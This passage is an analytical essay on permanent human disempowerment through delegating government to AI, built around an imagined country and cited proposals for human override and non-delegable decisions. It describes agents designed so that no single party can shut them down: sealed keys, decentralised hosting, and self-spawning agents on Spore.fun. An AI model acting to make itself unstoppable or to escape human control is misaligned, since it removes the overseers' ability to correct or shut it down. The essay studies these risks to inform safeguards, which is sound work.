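A parliament that cannot withstand the consequences of taking back a power today may be able to in ten years. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reserves the term "permanent human disempowerment" for a much worse condition, in which humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic means of restoring it. People could be numerous and prosperous in that condition. Extensive delegation does not meet this definition while people can still replace the AI systems or revise the arrangement, and a failure to regain control by a certain date does not prove that they never will.

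The analysis also distinguishes between how much influence people have now and their chance of avoiding its permanent loss. People under a human dictator may have almost no influence but a good chance of regaining it, because dictators die and armies change sides. Citizens of the imagined country might still have considerable influence when only dispatch is automated. But if machines are about to replace the patrols, they might have little chance of keeping it, because a mechanical police force need not die or change sides as long as other machines can repair it.

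The country's neighbours could also cut off its electricity or its supply of computer chips, so its parliament could lose control completely without losing it permanently. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push every state the same way, which would leave no outsider to help. That expectation needs its own evidence, because states have often competed hard without all adopting the same form of government. Some might also refuse to automate their police because they had seen what happened in a neighbouring country.

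### Software that nobody can switch off

Some AI agents that govern nobody are already very hard to stop. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes agents that keep the keys to their own cryptocurrency wallets in a sealed part of a processor, which even the machine's owner cannot read. They run on hardware belonging to many independent operators. Their payments and instructions go through a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers maintain and no single one can change. On the platform Spore.fun, even the developers who launch such agents cannot terminate them or access their keys, and the agents can create new agents.

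Hu and Rong use "sovereignty" to mean that, in practice, nobody acting alone can end an agent's existence. They distinguish this from autonomy, because an agent on an ordinary cloud server may work without supervision, but the cloud company can turn it off. They also don't claim that a sovereign agent rules, rightfully or otherwise. A Spore.fun agent would do well on the test of practical irreversibility, but no official treats its decisions as law. Another agent, Freysa, controlled a prize fund that people could win only by persuading it to pay. Nobody could overrule its decisions about the money, but it had no authority over anything else.

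Several parties acting together could still stop a Spore.fun agent. The operators could switch off their machines, and an agent could not pay for computing if its tokens became worthless. If the imagined country moved its benefits system onto such a network, no single company could comply with a statute ordering the system to be shut down. But parliament could stop funding the account it pays benefits from.

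The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "sovereign" differently in *Superintelligence* (2014), to mean an AI with an open-ended mandate to pursue broad, long-range goals in the world. He contrasted it with an oracle, which answers questions, and a genie, which carries out a command and waits for the next. His term describes how much an AI's makers have asked it to do, regardless of whether it has an off switch. An agent whose only task is to guard a prize fund might have no off switch, but it would not be a sovereign in Bostrom's sense.

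### Proposed limits

Caputo writes mainly about using AI to govern AI, but his lessons from administrative law would also apply to the imagined country. American law requires Congress to give an agency an intelligible principle to follow, so the country might let its benefits system apply fixed rates but not set them. Judges who cannot assess an agency's technical work can still check whether it considered the whole record and gave its true reasons rather than a justification it made up afterwards. Members of the public can comment on proposed rules, and they often know things the agency does not. Caputo also suggests reserving some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, for people.

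These rules restrain agencies because somebody enforces the ruling when a court rejects a decision. They would work well in the country while its police were human, but would do little once the AI systems also controlled the patrols, unless those systems obeyed the courts. AI might make one of the rules easier to apply, since researchers may be able to examine directly how a model reached its answer, which they cannot do with a human official.

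In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) propose a "Non-Delegable Core" of decisions that governments should never leave to algorithms. It covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or need a moral judgment that nobody could specify in advance. Under their proposal, a person must take part in each of these decisions and answer for it. They expect the pressure to delegate to grow as AI improves, because people find it harder to second-guess a system that is usually right.

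Engin and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that humans wrote the rules the system applies, but the cases at issue are ones that the people who wrote the rules could not foresee. The second is that another AI system could review the first, but this adds a step without adding anyone who can take responsibility. The third is that a good algorithm may be more consistent than a human office, and easier to inspect and challenge. Engin and colleagues accept this but reply that consistency does not supply a person who answers for the decision. That reply will not persuade everyone, because someone facing prison may care more about a low rate of wrongful convictions than about having a person to blame.

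Whether it works to reserve a core of decisions for people depends largely on how many there are. The country's 1,000 caseworkers work a total of 80,000 hours a fortnight. If they had to decide all two million benefit claims in that time, they would have less than two and a half minutes for each and would rubber-stamp the system's proposals. Deciding only the 20,000 claims that the system proposed to refuse or cut would give them four hours for each. They would also stay in practice, which would help if parliament wanted to take the work back.

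But a core that protects individuals may miss decisions that affect control. Buying a new tax system coerces nobody, yet it can determine whether parliament can replace its agents. Engin and colleagues warn that governments can lock future citizens into a technology, so they might count some of these purchases as irreversible. The country would be safer if it explicitly added the purchase of its own AI systems to the list.

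*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth holder of power, alongside the people, the state and companies, with each checking the others. It does not claim that AI is conscious or should have legal personhood. It considers five kinds of power: power over resources, information, how people interpret information, people who accept the holder's authority, and physical force. In the imagined country, AI systems gain power over resources through benefits and procurement, over information through dispatch, and over physical force through mechanical patrols. Departments that each reviewed only their own system might never notice how much power the systems had gained together.

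Albania's Constitutional Court took nearly the opposite approach when it held that AI cannot change who exercises public power or who answers for it. This approach is better for assigning blame, because otherwise a minister could blame the machine. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say that AI gets its legitimacy only from the people and institutions that rely on it. When a British grading algorithm marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools in 2020, it could not give reasons for its grades or promise to reform, and the government had to abandon it. A country could deny AI systems any legal power, as Albania's court did, and still track how much power they have in practice.

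Rost also requires that the power to override an AI system belong to identifiable human institutions, and that using it not demand abilities they lack. The saved payment list meets this standard because a clerk can use it without understanding the benefits system. A right to audit the model might not meet it, since the institution may lack the expertise to carry out the audit.

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. Each limit means giving up some benefit, and the larger the benefit, the more tempting it is to evade the limit. Countries that accept the limits may also lose ground to those that don't.

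In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. This may give governments time to prepare, and the three want them to reform institutions and make society more resilient. The slow progress of Albania's AI minister fits this view. The German municipalities fit it less well, because they received AI agents before the law on administrative procedure had caught up. A slow pace would help a parliament that used the time to build in overrides, but it would not refute Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which does not depend on fast change.

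### The case for delegating widely

Keeping people in charge has drawbacks too. Caputo cites research suggesting that algorithms can make better bail decisions than biased or inattentive judges, and he thinks AI may allow better government than human-run agencies can provide. Engin and colleagues accept that a state fails its citizens if it declines to use a system that would clearly serve them better. If a trustworthy system would pay two million people correctly and on time, parliament needs a good reason to insist on slower officials who make more mistakes.

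The philosopher Joseph Raz offers a possible justification, which Rost applies to AI. Raz considers an authority legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They don't need to understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. Twenty years of accurate payments would be a strong reason to trust the benefits system, provided somebody measured the accuracy independently. In the imagined country, the only figures on wrongly refused claims may come from the system itself.

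Another philosopher, Philip Pettit, would object even if the AI officials had a perfect record. He thinks people are dominated when somebody can interfere with them arbitrarily and they have no effective control over it, whether or not the interference happens. A supporter of wide delegation could reply that people who receive the wrong benefit are also at somebody's mercy, and that poor public services restrict their lives more than a power nobody abuses.

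Both sides could support a yearly rehearsal. For one week, people would assess the tax returns, pay benefits from the saved list, run the tenders and send out the police by telephone. Supporters of delegation could fairly measure how much better the AI systems were, and parliament would find out what it could still do without them. The police could start with one district.
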